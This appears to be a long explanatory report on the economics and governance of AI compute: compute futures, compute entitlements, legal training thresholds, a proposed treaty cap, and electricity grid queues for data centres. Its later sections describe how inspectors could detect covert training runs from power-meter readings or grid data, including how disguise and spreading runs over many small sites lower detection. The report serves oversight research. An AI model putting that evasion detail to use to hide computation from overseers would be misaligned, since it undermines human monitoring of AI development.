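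The promise to deliver electricity would also be hard to keep. Suppose an issuer with a 10-megawatt power station has a million one-kilowatt-hour notes in circulation. The station can generate enough to honour them all in 100 hours. But if every holder wants electricity on the same freezing evening, it can honour only 10,000 notes in the first hour, and the other 99% will have to wait. The issuer could offer cash instead, but then people would be relying on ordinary money again.

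### Compute as money

People have begun to describe computing power in similar terms. In August, when CME Group (2026), a large American derivatives exchange, announced contracts based on the rent of AI chips, one of its executives said, "Compute has become the currency of the AI age." CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, prefers to call compute "the new oil of the 21st century", according to GARP, an association of risk managers. Oil is the better comparison, since companies buy and sell huge amounts of it but do not use it as money.

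Compute would make even worse money than electricity. A battery can hold some of tonight's electricity until tomorrow, at a cost, but nobody can save an hour in which a chip sat idle. A currency could instead consist of promises of future chip-hours, but these would lose value as chips improved. An hour on today's best chip will be worth much less once a newer one does the same work in ten minutes. Defining the unit as a number of FLOP would make different chips comparable but would not prevent the loss of value. If the cost of a calculation halved every two years, savings held in FLOP would buy one thirty-second as much bread after ten years.

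Falling costs would also make compute a poor unit of account, because a baker would have to keep raising the price of bread in FLOP even if nothing about baking had changed. Compute could still serve as a means of payment between companies that use a lot of it. A cloud provider might pay a software supplier in computing credits, but the two would probably set the number of credits by their dollar value.

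### Compute as a commodity

Computing time can be traded without being used as money. Companies already rent chips by the hour, and data firms publish indices of rental prices. CME wants to add futures, which are contracts that fix a price now for a later date. Each would represent a month's rent of an Nvidia H100 chip or the newer B200.

Suppose a start-up will need 100 H100s for a month next spring, or 73,000 chip-hours, and can buy futures at $2 an hour. If the rent then rises to $3, the start-up will pay $219,000 for the chips instead of $146,000, but it will make $73,000 on the futures. If the rent falls to $1, it will save $73,000 on the chips and lose the same amount on the futures. Either way, it can plan on spending $146,000. A company that owns chips can sell futures to protect itself against falling rents.

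In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American regulator, gave the preliminary view that compute may not yet be standardised, interchangeable or widely traded enough for such contracts. Providers and customers set most rents in private deals, and rents vary greatly with the provider, the region and the contract. A start-up would be only partly protected if its own supplier raised its rent by more than the index rose.

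Manipulation is a more serious problem. Suppose a trader holds $100 million of futures on an index that depends on $200,000 of rentals a day. The trader could rent chips at inflated prices from a friendly company. If that raised the index by 5% at settlement, the trader would make $5 million for a small outlay. 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report, describes similar warnings from a computing start-up and from Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia. Piskorski thought the futures were useful in principle but that everything depended on how the index was built.

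Storage normally helps keep a commodity's present and future prices in line. If oil costs $70 today and $90 for delivery in a year, and storage and interest come to $5, a trader can buy oil, store it, sell it forward and make $15. As more traders do this, the gap narrows. Nobody can store chip-hours, so the price of compute futures would depend much more on guesses about future demand and new chips. Electricity futures have the same difficulty and still work, which suggests that compute futures could work too, though they call for caution.

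CME had planned to start trading on 5 October 2026, but the CFTC extended its review twice, and trading will not begin before early 2027. According to Bautzer (2026), in *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*, Duffy complained about the delay because the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product. A rival exchange, Intercontinental Exchange, plans its own contracts with the data firm Ornn. These contracts will be priced and settled in US dollars, as Chowdhry (2026) reports in *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*, so even the people building this market do not intend to use compute as money.

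### Compute as an entitlement

In a 2024 interview quoted by TechSpot, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wondered whether "universal basic compute" might replace universal basic income. He imagined that "everybody gets a slice of GPT-7's compute", which they could use, resell or donate to cancer research. In February 2025 he wrote that a "compute budget" might enable everyone on Earth to use a lot of AI, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman admits that AI's benefits may not be widely* (2025). By 2026 he had less faith in basic income and was proposing "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else", as quoted by Weeks, a critic of the idea.

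The first version resembles Technocracy's equal share of energy, except that people could sell their shares, as in Fleming's scheme. The right to sell makes a share very similar to a cash payment. If a share of compute sells for $10 a month, a farmer who has no use for it can take the $10, and a programmer who wants more can buy the farmer's share. The scheme would raise the same questions as any cash benefit, such as how much each person should receive and who should pay.

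The amounts would be modest at first. The CFTC cites an estimate by Federico Bandi that the AI computing capacity installed by the end of 2025 provided services worth $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year. If all of it were shared equally among 8.2 billion people, each would receive services worth about $50 to $160 a year, with nothing left for companies or laboratories. The total is growing quickly, but people are also quickly finding more uses for it.

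A share of computing power has one advantage over cash. If demand for AI raised the price of renting chips, people could still use the same amount of computing, whereas a fixed sum of money would buy less. But if chips became cheaper, the share would lose resale value, while the farmer's rent and food would cost as much as before. Stock in AI companies, or a stake in a public fund that owned such stock, would spread the profits without tying anyone's income to the price of a chip-hour. An OpenAI policy paper from April 2026 proposed such a fund.

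Weeks argues that real redistribution requires legislation and progressive taxes. This is a strong objection to relying on a company's goodwill, because a company that volunteers a share of its computing power can later reduce that share or change the terms. The objection doesn't apply to compute entitlements that a legislature requires and funds from taxes.

Governments already hand out computing time on a much smaller scale. The United States began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in 2024, which gives researchers time on public and donated machines, and several Chinese cities have issued vouchers that cover part of a company's computing bill. These programmes don't need compute to be money or to trade on a futures exchange. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 instead recommended improving the financial market for compute to give start-ups and academics access to it. A better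 market might help a start-up with unpredictable costs, but a university department with no budget for chips would still need a grant or a voucher.

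## Counting computation in AI law and checking it from power use, 2023 to 2026

Lawmakers have used compute as a threshold for regulating AI, which is much easier than using it as money because officials don't have to decide what an operation is worth or who should be allowed to perform it. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers to report to the US government on AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. The European Union set a lower threshold in its AI Act the following year, and California and New York have since passed laws of their own.

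### Why regulators chose computation

Regulators would rather sort AI models by how dangerous they are, but they cannot test a model before it exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that advanced AI lacks the long record of past failures that aviation regulators can use, and proposes computation as a practical, though indirect, substitute. A company that has its chips and a training schedule can estimate months ahead how much computation a model will use. Officials can then require an audit before training starts, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests.

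A threshold also exempts most companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that lawmakers in many fields use thresholds to spare some firms the cost of compliance. Without a threshold, a start-up that adapts another company's model to book dental appointments might face the same paperwork as the model's developer.

Computation also requires equipment that officials can find. A developer can copy a dataset or an algorithm in minutes without leaving much trace, but AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *Topic Overview* (2026) by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the most advanced models need thousands of these chips and that few companies make them. The War Production Board had a similar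 advantage when it checked steel allotments at the mills instead of in every workshop.

### Estimating a training run

One way to estimate training computation is to start from the hardware. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) at 40% of their peak speed:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Computation can also be estimated from the model's design. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and learns from text cut into word fragments, called tokens. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹² × 5 × 10¹³, or 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Many models use only some of their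 parameters for each token, and only those count. A regulator who knows both the hardware and the design can check one estimate against the other.

The hardware estimate is easy to get wrong because a chip's speed depends on how precisely it stores numbers. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers. If the developer in the example used 8-bit numbers at the same 40% utilisation, the chips would perform 6.2 × 10²⁶ operations in the same 90 days.

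If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the cluster draws 140 megawatts and uses about 0.30 terawatt-hours in 90 days. That would supply about 29,000 average US homes for a year, but it is only 0.06% of the IEA's estimate of the electricity all data centres used in 2025.

The link between the two totals holds only for that type of chip. Analysts often measure a chip's performance in H100-equivalents, and the chip in the example is about as fast as one H100. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, gives figures that imply about 1.0 kilowatt per H100-equivalent for servers with Nvidia's newer B200 chips, including cooling. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile of a Chinese data centre, implies about 2.1 kilowatts even without cooling. The same training run, still at 40% utilisation, would use very different amounts of electricity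 on each:

| Hardware | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent | Electricity for 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| B200 servers, with cooling | 1.0 | 0.22 TWh |
| Chips in the example, with cooling | 1.4 | 0.30 TWh |
| Huawei chips at Horinger, without cooling | 2.1 | 0.45 TWh |

If a law capped each training run at 0.30 terawatt-hours, a developer with B200s could perform about 4.3 × 10²⁶ operations and one with Huawei's chips fewer than 2.1 × 10²⁶. The developer with more efficient chips could therefore train a much larger model under the same cap. Lawmakers who want to limit or monitor computation have to count operations, even though electricity is easier to measure.

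### What the laws require

The thresholds in current law are all round numbers. The last column shows how long the 100,000 chips in the example would take to reach each one.

| Rule | Training threshold | Status | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | Issued October 2023, rescinded January 2025 | 29 days |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force | 3 days |
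| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Signed September 2025, took effect January 2026 | 29 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Signed December 2025, with a start date of January 2027 | 29 days |

The American order mainly required developers to report to the government. In the EU, regulators presume that a model above the threshold poses "systemic risk", and its developer takes on extra duties such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. California requires developers above its threshold to publish safety information and places stricter duties on those with large revenues. California also counts the computation a developer uses to fine-tune a model after its initial training.

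None of these rules imposes duties based on inference, the computation a model performs when people use it. *Beyond Training* (2026) found the same gap in every compute threshold it surveyed.

### Fixed thresholds and a growing supply of chips

A threshold that covers only the largest models today will soon cover many more. By mid-2026 the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, fifty times the EU's threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, leading models would use ten times as much computation after about 17 months, and a threshold set at their earlier level would no longer single them out.

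Growth in the supply of chips makes such runs possible. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold growth in 2023. By January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Running together at 40% of their peak speed, they could have performed 10²⁶ operations in less than five hours.

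Counting chips alone would understate this growth. Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips were faster, as *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* explains.

A country can also have plenty of electricity and still lack compute. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite photographs of its cooling units to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and from that how much power the computers could draw. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably there. By November 2026 the site had about 113,000 operating chips, with the computing power of 81,000 H100s.

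The Horinger site has roughly 7% of the compute of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, though the uncertainty in the Horinger estimate alone puts the figure anywhere from 3% to 12%. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data centre hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, so the comparison does not depend on Horinger being unusually small.

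China has abundant energy but is short of chips. US export controls have left Huawei behind Nvidia in performance and efficiency. Huawei's main chip at Horinger does about three-quarters of the work of an Nvidia H100, while Nvidia's B200 does about two and a half times as much as an H100. Huawei also struggles to make enough chips because it is short of the fast memory they need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's usable supply of this memory in 2026 is 73 times Huawei's.

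This resembles the workshop that had electricity left over because it had too few machines. Another megawatt-hour at Horinger would produce little extra computation, while another thousand chips would produce a lot. An American company with chips in a warehouse and no grid connection has the opposite problem. A limit on electricity would hold back the American company much more than Huawei.

Horinger is still large enough to reach the legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations. At 40% of peak speed, it could do so in about five weeks, compared with less than three days for Colossus 2. Colossus 2's fourteenfold lead in hardware is important in a race between companies, but a company with the slower machine can still cross the threshold by running it for longer.

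### How well computation predicts risk

Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable if the methods and data are equally good. But researchers keep finding better methods. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists better data, training techniques and model designs as ways to raise capability without more computation. Parshall uses a figure of about threefold a year for the current rate of improvement in algorithms. If that continues, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and about 3.7 × 10²⁴, well below the EU's threshold, in three.

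Regulators are therefore under pressure to move a threshold in both directions. They have a reason to raise it as chips become more plentiful and ordinary models cross it, and a reason to lower it because better algorithms may make dangerous capabilities possible below it. One proposal is to measure "effective compute", which treats better algorithms as if they were extra computation. With a threefold improvement in algorithms, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would count as 3 × 10²⁵. But officials would have to estimate the improvement and developers could dispute the estimate, so the measure would lose much of the objectivity that made computation attractive.

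Another difficulty is that training totals don't count the computation a model uses after training. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it writes, so one with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations for a 1,000-token answer. If it works through a hard problem for a million tokens, it needs a thousand times as much. The extra computation may let it solve a problem it would otherwise fail, without changing its training total. If the model's users generated 10 trillion tokens a day, this use would also reach 10²⁶ operations in 50 days.

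Even a count of those operations would miss some of the growth in what people can do with AI. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times while its raw computing power grew 2.6 times.

Leaving inference out of a threshold makes practical sense, however, because a developer can estimate training computation in advance but cannot know how many questions people will ask. By the time the total passed a limit, the model would already be in use. Rules about inference would be better suited to monitoring how companies run their models than to deciding which models to examine before release.

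Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one, creates a problem much like that of embodied energy. Suppose the larger model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the smaller one took 10²⁴. Counted alone, the smaller model falls below every threshold in the table, although much of its ability comes from the larger model. If regulators added the larger model's computation to the smaller one's, almost every small model produced this way would count as one of the world's largest. As with the shale plant in the 1970s, the total depends on the system boundary, and an exact count of operations does not show where to draw it.

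The amount of computation a model uses also doesn't indicate its purpose. A weather model might use far more than a model that helps design toxins. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that compute can be a poor proxy for risk, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) accepts this point but defends thresholds.

The defence of compute thresholds is that they can be useful without measuring risk well. If crossing a threshold only requires a developer to register a model, the developer of a harmless model has to do some unnecessary paperwork, while the government learns who is building the most powerful systems. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) likewise describes a threshold as an "initial filter". According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), lawmakers rely on thresholds mainly because they are an easy, if imperfect, way to identify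 models that need attention.

This reply is convincing for reporting duties, but less so for rules that would stop a company from releasing a model. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* agrees that such rules require careful weighing of costs and benefits, and criteria that can change. The reply also works better for harmless models above the threshold, which officials will clear after examining them, than for dangerous models below it, which officials may never examine. A law can reduce this problem by letting officials add models to the list for other reasons, as the EU's law does.

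### Proposals to cap computation by treaty

Scher and colleagues would go much further than any existing law. Their draft treaty, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, is meant to prevent the creation of superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, until people know how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country. It would sort training runs into three bands:

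| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

The ban would cover new models of a fairly ordinary size. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models.

Governments would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and put any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of peak speed, they would take 18 days to perform 10²² operations and about five years to perform 10²⁴. The chip limit therefore supports the training limit, because a single small cluster could not reach the banned range in a reasonable time.

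Weitzman's test favours a cap when harm rises steeply at some point, and Scher and colleagues expect such a rise because they fear human extinction. But they chose a low limit because, they say, nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. Someone who shares their view of the danger can reasonably accept losing many useful models to that limit, but there is much less reason to accept the loss if one expects harm to rise gradually.

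Better algorithms also weaken the cap. If they improve threefold a year, governments would have to cut the limit from 10²⁴ to about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year to hold capability constant. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban some research into AI methods. This follows from their aim, but it gives up the main practical advantage of regulating computation, which is that inspectors can count chips in a warehouse. To find out what researchers were working on, they would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers.

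*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also proposes compute limits that would trigger a pause in development and that regulators could revise quickly. No country has adopted such a cap, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

### Recognising training from a power meter

Countries that signed such a treaty would want evidence that did not come from the companies under inspection. An inspector can attach a power meter outside the computers and seal it against tampering. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether readings from such a meter can show that a data centre is training a model when its owner claims to be only serving users.

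Their method relies on the regular rise and fall of power use during training. Thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, which takes less power, and this cycle repeats about once a second. Serving users produces no such steady cycle because their requests arrive at irregular times. In a real training run, the cycle's frequency drifts because every chip has to wait for the slowest one. Kimpson and colleagues therefore divided each recording into overlapping 16-second pieces, measured the strength of each possible frequency in every piece, and searched for a strong frequency that changed only gradually from one piece to the next.

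They had no recordings from a real data centre, so they simulated them. For each test they compared 200 five-minute recordings dominated by a large training run with 200 in which the data centre was mainly serving users. Both sets included some smaller training jobs. They set the alarm so that 1% of the second set would trigger it by mistake. The method detected every training run when the beat was steady or drifted moderately, and 96% when it drifted most. A simpler search for a fixed beat detected 98% of the steady runs but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

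The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Modern equipment can easily do this, but a billing meter that records a total every 15 minutes would be useless.

A test with a 1% false-alarm rate, applied every five minutes, would set off about three false alarms a day at an honest data centre, because a day contains 288 five-minute periods. To reduce this number, Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence from all the periods and raised an alarm only when the total became very unlikely for an honest operator. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this method produced three false alarms. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts. At the simulated rate, monitoring a thousand honest data centres for a day would produce one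 or two false alarms, few enough for inspectors to investigate each in person.

The high detection rates are for operators who do not disguise their training, and disguise can lower them. In the hardest case Kimpson and colleagues tested, the combined method still caught 87% of runs within a day. In a small experiment, the disguise nearly doubled the computation needed to train the model.

All these figures depend on the accuracy of the simulation. Its model of training draws on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built their own model of serving users and have not compared it with real recordings. The false-alarm rate is the least certain of their results because it depends mainly on that second model. Some other kinds of computing also have a regular cycle and could trigger the alarm. An inspector would first need to learn the normal pattern at each site, and could then treat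 an alarm as a reason to visit but not as proof.

A treaty with a limit on training size would also require inspectors to know how much computation had taken place. Power readings are much less useful for that because the energy used per operation varies, so they constrain the total only weakly, according to Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

### Looking for undeclared data centres

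Metering known data centres does not help inspectors find undeclared ones. Parshall studied whether the American electricity grid could reveal undeclared sites with as few as 16 chips, the number that Scher and colleagues would allow without monitoring. With servers and cooling, 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts, roughly as much as 20 average homes.

The amount of power alone is not enough to identify them. Federal survey data suggest that about 943,000 of the 5.9 million US commercial buildings use more than 25 kilowatts on average. Koopmanschap and Barten make the same point about much larger loads. Parshall therefore also looked at the load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand. An office busy by day and empty at night has a load factor of about 0.5, while chips that train a model around the clock have a load factor close to 1.

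Very few ordinary buildings look like that, but Parshall's two sources give very different rates. In a sample of 796 metered buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. In a national computer model, the equivalent of seven or eight buildings out of 492,000 did. The metered sample's rate would give about 3,700 false leads across all 492,000 buildings. The sample was not nationally representative, so the true number could be well below that, but even 3,700 would be manageable, given that the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

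Utilities have already used similar methods to find hidden loads of this size. In the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. The power company, BC Hydro, looked for gaps between the electricity entering each part of its network and the total on its customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. This is stronger evidence that a utility can find many small sites than a simulation provides. However, BC Hydro was looking for stolen power, and an undeclared data centre might pay its bills.

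Meter data would not single out every site, so Parshall also calculated how many random inspections would be needed. The chance of missing every hidden site is:

(1 − share of candidate sites inspected)^(number of hidden sites)

In one case, a developer spreads a run of 10²⁶ FLOP over 131 small sites among about 235,000 candidates. If inspectors visit 2.3% of the candidates, or about 2,650 a year for two years, the chance of missing all 131 is about 5%. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would use only 13 sites, and inspectors would need about 24,000 visits a year to have the same chance of finding at least one. The method is therefore much better suited to enforcing the American thresholds than the EU's, and Scher and colleagues' ban begins ten times lower still. The estimates assume that inspectors recognise a hidden site whenever they visit one.

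Searching meter data on this scale would affect many people who have nothing to do with AI. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers with unusually high electricity use to help them find cannabis growers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, has sued. Parshall doesn't address the legal questions but notes that American businesses are less protected from such searches than households. A government could reduce the intrusion by examining only commercial customers above a certain size, since a 16-chip cluster would be very conspicuous in a home.

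Parshall's approach also requires inspectors to trust the grid's meters. That is reasonable when a government is enforcing its own laws, but much less so when it is checking a rival whose state-owned utility supplies the readings. The sealed meter that Kimpson and colleagues have in mind is more promising for checking a rival, although it works only at sites inspectors are allowed to enter.

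## Deciding which data centres get electricity, 2024 to 2026

Most data centres are easy to find because their developers have to ask a utility for electricity, often years in advance. In parts of the United States, developers are now asking for several times what the grid can supply. Utilities and grid operators created queues for these requests to keep the system reliable. Because AI chips need electricity, the queues now also help determine which companies can expand their AI capacity, and when.

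### How a large load joins the grid

A large load is a customer, such as a data centre, whose demand is big enough to need its own study before it connects. The US Department of Energy suggested a threshold of 20 megawatts in October 2025, according to the law firm White & Case. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees electricity transmission between states, has since leaned towards 50 megawatts at a single site. That figure comes from FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), addressed to PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. In PJM's region a connection goes roughly like this:

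1. The developer asks the local utility for power, say 200 megawatts from 2029. The utility or another supplier asks PJM for transmission service on the developer's behalf.
2. PJM checks whether the grid has room. If that takes a detailed study, the customer requesting the service pays for it.
3. If the new demand would overload equipment, the companies that own the lines plan upgrades, such as a bigger substation.
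4. The data centre connects when the upgrades are finished.

A project that may never be built can hold up every project behind it in the queue. Suppose a substation has 300 megawatts to spare. One developer applied in 2024 for 200 megawatts, and a second applied in 2025 for the same amount. The substation can supply the first, but the second needs a new line that will take four years to build. If the first developer then gives up, the second can connect without the new line, and the engineers have to repeat their study.

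This procedure does not depend on what the computers will do. If the first developer plans to store holiday videos and the second plans to run a model that reads medical scans, the first developer still goes first. An AI company that does not want to wait can buy a site that already has a connection, which is why sites owned by Bitcoin miners such as Hut 8 have become so valuable.

Big data centres also need rules for their daily operation. According to FERC, the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs a grid in the central United States, requires large loads to send live data on their demand and to let SPP disconnect them remotely. They may not raise or lower their demand by more than 20 megawatts a minute, so a 200-megawatt data centre would normally take at least ten minutes to power down. Generators have to match every change in demand, and they cannot easily do so when demand changes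 within a second by as much as a small city uses.

### Requests for data centres that may never exist

By the summer of 2026, customers had asked to connect about 474 gigawatts of new demand in Texas, around 90% of it for data centres. The trade publication Utility Dive reports that the total is more than five times the Texas grid's record demand. The data centres' share, about 427 gigawatts, is nearly eight times the average draw of all the world's data centres in 2025.

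Experts think a substantial part of the Texas queue is speculative or duplicated. Developers don't know which utility will be quickest, so a developer that wants a single 500-megawatt data centre may apply in five places. Its applications then add 2,500 megawatts to the queues, though it needs only 500. Other applicants have no customer yet and hope to sell the site once it has power.

Planners cannot ignore the queue, because some of the data centres in it will be built. Texas would need about 47 gigawatts if a tenth of the requests there turn into working data centres, and about 95 if a fifth do. The difference is more than half the state's record demand, and power plants with that much capacity take years to build.

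Demand forecasts in PJM's region have moved sharply in both directions. ComEd, the utility that serves Chicago, told PJM to expect 11 gigawatts of extra demand from large loads by 2040, 6 gigawatts more than it had submitted a year earlier. Then, in the autumn of 2026, several utilities lowered their forecasts. PJM had been planning an emergency purchase of 6,800 megawatts of new supply, but Howland (2026) reported in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that analysts at the bank Jefferies calculated it might now need as little as 630 megawatts, a drop of more than 90% in a few months.

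The wartime agencies' requests for carbon steel exceeded the supply by a smaller margin, just over a quarter. Each agency also made one request to one committee, which knew roughly how many ships and tanks the agency was building. A data centre developer can apply to many utilities, which may not see its other applications.

The wartime remedy was to give each agency a definite tonnage. Some utilities have tried a similar remedy using financial commitments. In 2023 AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data centres in central Ohio. In 2025 the state's regulators let it require new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they had signed up for, even if they used less, for up to 12 years. Requests in its queue fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Some applicants who withdrew may have had real projects but been unable to take on the financial risk, but many had probably never expected to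 build anything.

### FERC, PJM and the states

PJM runs auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year. FERC (2026) noted in a June order that the auction for the year beginning in June 2027 fell 6.6 gigawatts short of what PJM needs for a reliable supply. PJM expects 70 gigawatts of new demand from large loads by 2038, and about 15 gigawatts of power plants have closed since 2022.

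PJM's independent market monitor wanted PJM to connect a large data centre only when there were enough lines and power plants to serve it reliably. FERC unanimously refused, according to NYSRC's *FERC Denies PJM IMM Large Loads Complaint* (2026), because the monitor had not proved that PJM's existing rules were unreasonable or that PJM was breaking them. Consumer advocates from several states had supported the monitor. Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, agreed that the problem was real but objected to "rationing" connections. He wanted new power plants sooner and incentives for data centres to cut their demand, RTO Insider reported.

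On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered PJM and the five other regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to defend their rules for large loads or propose better ones within 60 days. FERC listed five subjects, including faster studies, protection for other customers against rising costs, and new services for data centres willing to use less power when the grid is strained. The orders did not themselves change any operator's rules, as the law firm Foley & Lardner points out in *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. Applicants would get power much as before, but through a clearer procedure. Large loads would sign agreements to reduce the risk that other customers would have to pay for upgrades. Those that had chosen an interruptible service would lose power first.

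Consumer advocates from five states thought this was too weak, and complained in July that FERC had not dealt with how customers would share the cost of upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). Buckeye, an organisation that commented to FERC, said that about 10 gigawatts of growth in and around northern Virginia was followed by $12 billion of transmission investment, or $1.2 million per megawatt. At that rate, a 200-megawatt data centre requires $240 million of new equipment. If it uses only 80 megawatts and pays in proportion to its use, it covers $96 million and everyone else pays $144 million. With an 85% minimum like AEP Ohio's, it would cover $204 million.

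PJM went further than FERC had asked. In August it proposed to let new data centres connect without waiting for new power plants, on condition that they lost power first in a shortage. The rule would cover new loads of at least 50 megawatts that had not secured their own supply by June 2027. PJM would cut them off before it called on the factories and other customers who already accept payment for using less in an emergency. It would compensate the data centres at half the penalty rate in that existing scheme, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*. Data centres that brought their own generation or were already connected would be exempt.

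This plan would have kept households' power on for longer, but it did not settle who would pay for new power plants. PJM has no authority to divide costs among retail customers. Its board chair, Paula Conboy, wrote that "state action will be essential" (quoted in Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*).

FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October. FERC said mainly that the plan intruded on the states' authority and might discriminate unfairly between customers (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). State regulators have traditionally decided how a data centre joins the grid, while FERC governs transmission between states. The ruling left no agreement on where data centres without matching generation should come in the order of cuts, and it left the matter largely to 13 state governments that may not agree.

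The Energy Department was more concerned with who pays. In a filing that October, it asked for a way to track continuously whether each project opens "or is delayed, reduced, or cancelled" (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). Tracking would show which developer's forecast had led to a new power plant, so that the developer could be charged for it instead of other ratepayers. The War Production Board got the same kind of information from the mills' monthly reports. Tracking would also expose duplicate requests if utilities compared their records, but it would not move anyone up the queue or decide whose power is cut first.

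In November the grid operators sent FERC their proposals. PJM wants to study new loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). This could save money, because a power plant next to a data centre may make a new line unnecessary, and it should favour developers who arrive with a plant. Other operators concentrated on flexible demand, data centres that bring their own supply, and making costs visible. The order in which electricity users in PJM's region would have their power cut was still undecided. According to Latitude Media's *What the midterms mean for data center developers in PJM* (2026), many of the politicians who won state elections that month had campaigned on energy bills and limits on data centres, and they will help to write the curtailment rules.

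### Six ways to choose

These disputes involve several different rules for choosing among applicants, and most grids now combine two or three of them.

| Rule | Who does best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Whoever applied early | Rewards early and duplicate applications |
| Deposits and minimum payments | Developers with firm plans and money | Small deposits deter nobody, and large ones exclude small companies |
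| Bring your own generation | Companies that can get turbines or long contracts | More fuel burned, and the plant may be late |
| Interruptible service | Data centres that can pause work | Fails if they do not cut when asked |
| Auction | Whoever can earn most from a megawatt | Rich buyers outbid more useful ones |
| Moratorium | Everyone already connected | Blocks good projects along with bad ones |

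How well a deposit works depends on its size. SPP charges a $10,000 fee and a $100,000 deposit for its main study of a large load, and another $200,000 if the project needs a more detailed electrical study. FERC accepted that these charges would discourage speculative requests. They may discourage amateurs, but a 500-megawatt AI data centre costs billions of dollars, and its developer might pay $310,000 for a chance at a connection worth far more. A minimum payment that lasts for years, as in Ohio, is a much better test of whether a developer means to build.

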